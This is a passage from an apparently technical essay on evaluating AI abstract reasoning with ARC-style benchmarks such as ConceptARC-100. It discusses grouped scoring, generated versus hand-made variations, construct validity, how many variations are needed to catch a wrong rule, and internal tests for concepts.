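Grouped items also let a tester measure how often a solver gets every item in a group right. Contrast sets, ConceptARC-100 and PotARCin all report such a score. It is easy to misread because it depends on the number of items in a group as well as on how reliable the solver is.

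Qwen3.5-27B solved 63.5% of the test inputs in ConceptARC-100, and it solved all ten of a task's inputs on 23% of tasks. If its results on those ten inputs were independent and every task were equally hard, it would solve all ten on about 1% of tasks (0.635¹⁰). If it always solved either all ten or none, it would solve all ten on 63.5% of tasks. Its successes therefore clearly cluster by task, but far from completely.

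We can estimate r from this with a simple statistical model in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). With a mean of 63.5% and r = 0.4, it predicts that Qwen3.5-27B would solve all ten inputs on 23.5% of tasks and none on 5.8%, while the actual figures were 23.2% and 6.8%. So Qwen3.5-27B solves some tasks nearly every time, some almost never, and many at rates in between, rather than being equally unreliable on all of them.

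The same model predicts that Qwen3.5-27B would solve every input on 42% of these tasks if each task had only three inputs. A reader comparing 42% on one benchmark with 23% on another might think the second had exposed a weakness, when the benchmarks differed only in the number of inputs per task.

We can also use an r of 0.4 to estimate how precise the concept scores are. Each concept in ConceptARC-100 has 1,000 test inputs, which are equivalent to about 217 independent ones if r is the same within a concept. The margin of error for one run at 50% accuracy is then about 7 points, compared with 25 points for the original concept groups. It is smaller mostly because there are ten times as many tasks.

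Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, found the same clustering in VARC, the small vision transformer. With one attempt, it solved 47.1% of ConceptARC's test inputs and every input in 23.8% of the tasks. They correctly conclude that the model doesn't solve the tasks consistently, but if its results on each input had been independent, it would have solved every input in only about 10% of the tasks.

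It therefore seems best to report both scores, along with the number of items per group. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) does something similar with puzzles from generators that each produce one family. It scores individual puzzles and also totals the results by generator to see how many families a model's success extends to.

### Hand-made and generated variations

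People can invent instances that no existing program covers, whereas a generator can only recombine its parts. Many generators aren't designed to produce new rules. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) notes that RE-ARC, which has a generator for each of 400 ARC training tasks, adds only new instances of known rules.

An experiment by Deliège and colleagues suggests how much this matters. They took a version of VARC trained on the ARC training tasks and extra examples from RE-ARC, and tested it on puzzles in which a single coloured cell moves up to five places horizontally and vertically. When they adjusted only the task embedding, the list of numbers that represents the rule, VARC solved 11.6% of the puzzles in one attempt. It solved all of them when they retrained the whole network. Training on many extra examples of the same rules had not prepared VARC for some very simple new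 ones.

Generators take much less work per item. *ConceptARC at Scale* calls writing so many test inputs by hand prohibitively laborious. But someone has to write the generator first, and in this case the researchers also reviewed all 1,600 tasks. They used OpenAI's Codex to help write the code, which may reduce the effort of writing generators more than that of checking them.

A mistake in a hand-made answer key usually affects a few items, like the three symbol problems in Stevenson and colleagues' study, while a mistake in a generator can affect everything it produces. An automatic check that uses the same program won't find the mistake. *PotARCin* reports that some of the programs considered for checking answers implemented a rule close to the intended one but not identical to it.

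A generator can also build a shortcut into every item. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* guards against this by screening its tasks with 12 programs that each try a shortcut. It also picks new colours for every pair of grids and prints a key to them along one edge. A solver that relied on the usual order of the colour codes, as Gemini did on ConceptARC, would probably do badly on these tasks.

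Generated items have an advantage once a test is public, because the tester can make new ones. The new items may still follow rules the model saw in training, however. Pathway's training data included ConceptARC itself, along with examples from RE-ARC and Moffitt's generators, so the model's 78% on ConceptARC's test inputs is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar tasks. Engdahl and colleagues also generated new puzzles after training had finished, which is a much better test, though the puzzles still used operations like those in the training data.

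### Whether the score measures the concept

Psychologists call a test valid for a construct, such as intelligence or a grasp of sameness, if its scores are good evidence about that construct. More precise scores don't make a test more valid, since the colour-only solver would still have scored about 90% on a larger sample of the same badly balanced pairs.

*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a dispute among psychologists over the validity of a 2007 study. Infants watched a wooden shape with googly eyes struggle up a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and the infants then usually reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others.

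In 2012, a second team pointed out that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the scenes with the helper. When the team made it bounce in both kinds of scene, the infants chose the two characters about equally often. The first team's lead author disputed this in 2015, but in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference. The first study had varied helping and bouncing together, much as an unbalanced sameness test varies shape and colour together.

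Similar checks seem to be uncommon in AI. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks offered evidence that they measured what they were meant to. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.52).

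They recommend measuring unrelated demands separately, as Lewis and Mitchell did when they asked models to name neighbouring letters. They also suggest checking whether the items represent the whole range of tasks. For example, exams that ban calculators tend to use convenient numbers, so a high score may not carry over to problems with larger numbers.

Concept-based tests have a validity problem because a label such as "Inside and Outside" may not correspond to a single ability. The tasks in that group all depend on what lies inside what, but a solver could use ten unrelated procedures to solve them. An annotator recognised nearly all the intended concepts in ConceptARC-100, which shows that the groups make sense to a person, but does not show that solving one task in a group is related to solving another.

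Psychologists would normally check that a test's scores correlate with scores on tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and not with scores on tests of other things (discriminant validity). If the "Inside and Outside" tasks all test the same concept, success on one should predict success on another better than it predicts success on a counting task. Strong models do better on both kinds of task, so the tester would first have to allow for overall ability.

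The published scores are weak evidence that the concept groups in ConceptARC-100 measure different skills. Gemma-4-31B scored about 5 points lower than Qwen3.5-27B overall, but 8 points higher on Same and Different and 12 points lower on Order. If the groups all measured one general skill, we would expect the gap to be more even. But each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the differences might reflect the format of the puzzles in each group.

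Researchers outside concept-based evaluation also ask whether benchmarks can be repaired. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks they are broken but fixable. Hardt also studies why they have driven progress despite their faults. One possible reason is that a test can rank systems usefully even if it doesn't measure the ability it is named after.

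### How many variations, and how hard

The less often a wrong rule fails, the more variations a tester needs to detect it. If the rule gives the wrong answer on a share f of independent variations, it gives the right answer on all n of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A rule that fails 10% of the time goes undetected 73% of the time with three variations and 35% of the time with ten. The tester needs 29 variations to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

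This only covers failures within the range the tester samples, and that range often matters more than the number of variations. Engdahl and colleagues gave their model puzzles that required sorting bars by height, with two to four bars in the demonstrations. The model was nearly perfect with up to five bars. Given two attempts, it solved 29 of 36 grids with six bars, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. A tester who stopped at five bars could have run thousands of variations without finding a problem.

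However, eight bars are also more work than four, so the model might have learned the right rule but failed to carry it out. The researchers partly separated these explanations by keeping the test grids the same and changing only the demonstrations. In a rerun with eight bars, the model got none of 24 grids right after short demonstrations and 13 right when one demonstration also had eight bars. In a puzzle about frames nested five deep, the same change raised its score from 19 to all 24.

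The model could evidently handle five nested frames, and had failed on some of the grids because the demonstrations did not go that deep. With eight bars, it failed nearly half the time even after a matching demonstration, so execution was probably a problem there too. The errors in the main experiment fit this reading. The sorting answers usually had the wrong dimensions, while the nesting answers typically had just one mistake about what was inside what.

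Testers can control difficulty by keeping the test input fixed, but only when the variation is in the demonstrations. If the test items change, testers need other evidence that the old and new versions are equally hard. They usually rely on human scores, which can mislead when a change is easy for people and hard for models, as the dispute over shuffled alphabets showed. They can also measure a specific demand and adjust for it, as Długosz and colleagues did with the size of the numbers in GSM-Symbolic, but this doesn't account for demands nobody has thought to measure.

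### Evidence from inside a model

Researchers can also look for a shared concept in a model's internal activity. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) proposed an early way to do this in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. They based their tests on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts and modeled them on unit tests in programming, which are small checks that one part of a program behaves as specified.

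One study trained image classifiers on 18 invented categories with names such as "dax" and "blick". Each category combines a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and an outline (clean or fuzzy). The study then asked four questions about five networks.

| Test | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The answer changes when the relevant visual feature changes | About 98% accuracy |
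| Token of a type | A detector for "vertical", trained on some categories, also works on others | Well above chance, and better after training on more categories |
| Modular | Removing "vertical" from the internal activity leaves "oval" detectable | Mostly passed |
| Causal | Removing "vertical" stops the network from using layout to choose a category | All five failed |

The token-of-a-type test comes closest to checking whether a label names one thing. A detector that learned "vertical" from a single category was around 75% accurate on unseen categories, compared with 33% by guessing for a layout or shape and 50% for an outline. The networks therefore represented "vertical" in a fairly similar way whether the shapes were ovals or rectangles.

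In the causal test, Lovering and Pavlick removed the information that their detectors used, but the networks could still tell the categories apart by the feature that was supposed to be gone. The detectors may have found information that the networks did not need for their answers. The removal method may also be at fault, because it deletes only one simple kind of pattern and may leave other traces of the concept. The researchers say they can't tell which explanation is right.

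In an online study of 150 people, the majority answer matched the correct category only 63% of the time, partly because the fuzzy edges were hard to see. The researchers reasonably treat this as a limit on perception, since someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk can still have the concept of a cat.

Deliège and colleagues give another reason not to equate readable information with information that a model uses. When VARC adapts to a new task, it usually adjusts the whole network along with the task embedding. A simple classifier could then identify a ConceptARC task's concept from its embedding only 21.3% of the time, compared with about 6% by guessing. This rose to 60.6% when the researchers adjusted only the embedding.

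Yet in a related experiment with a version of VARC trained on ARC, the usual procedure solved 47.1% of ConceptARC's test inputs, compared with 24.0% when only the embedding could change. The usual procedure can store a rule in the rest of the network, which the classifier did not use, so poor classifier results from one part of the network are weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

A causal test would be more informative. *ConceptARC at Scale* suggests one for actions, which testers could adapt to a whole concept group. They could find the activity that represents "inside" in one set of tasks, alter it during a different task from the same group, and see whether the model now recolours the markers outside the rectangle. If the model acted on objects outside across many tasks with different actions, while its counting stayed intact, that would be strong evidence that it uses one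 representation of "inside" for all of them.
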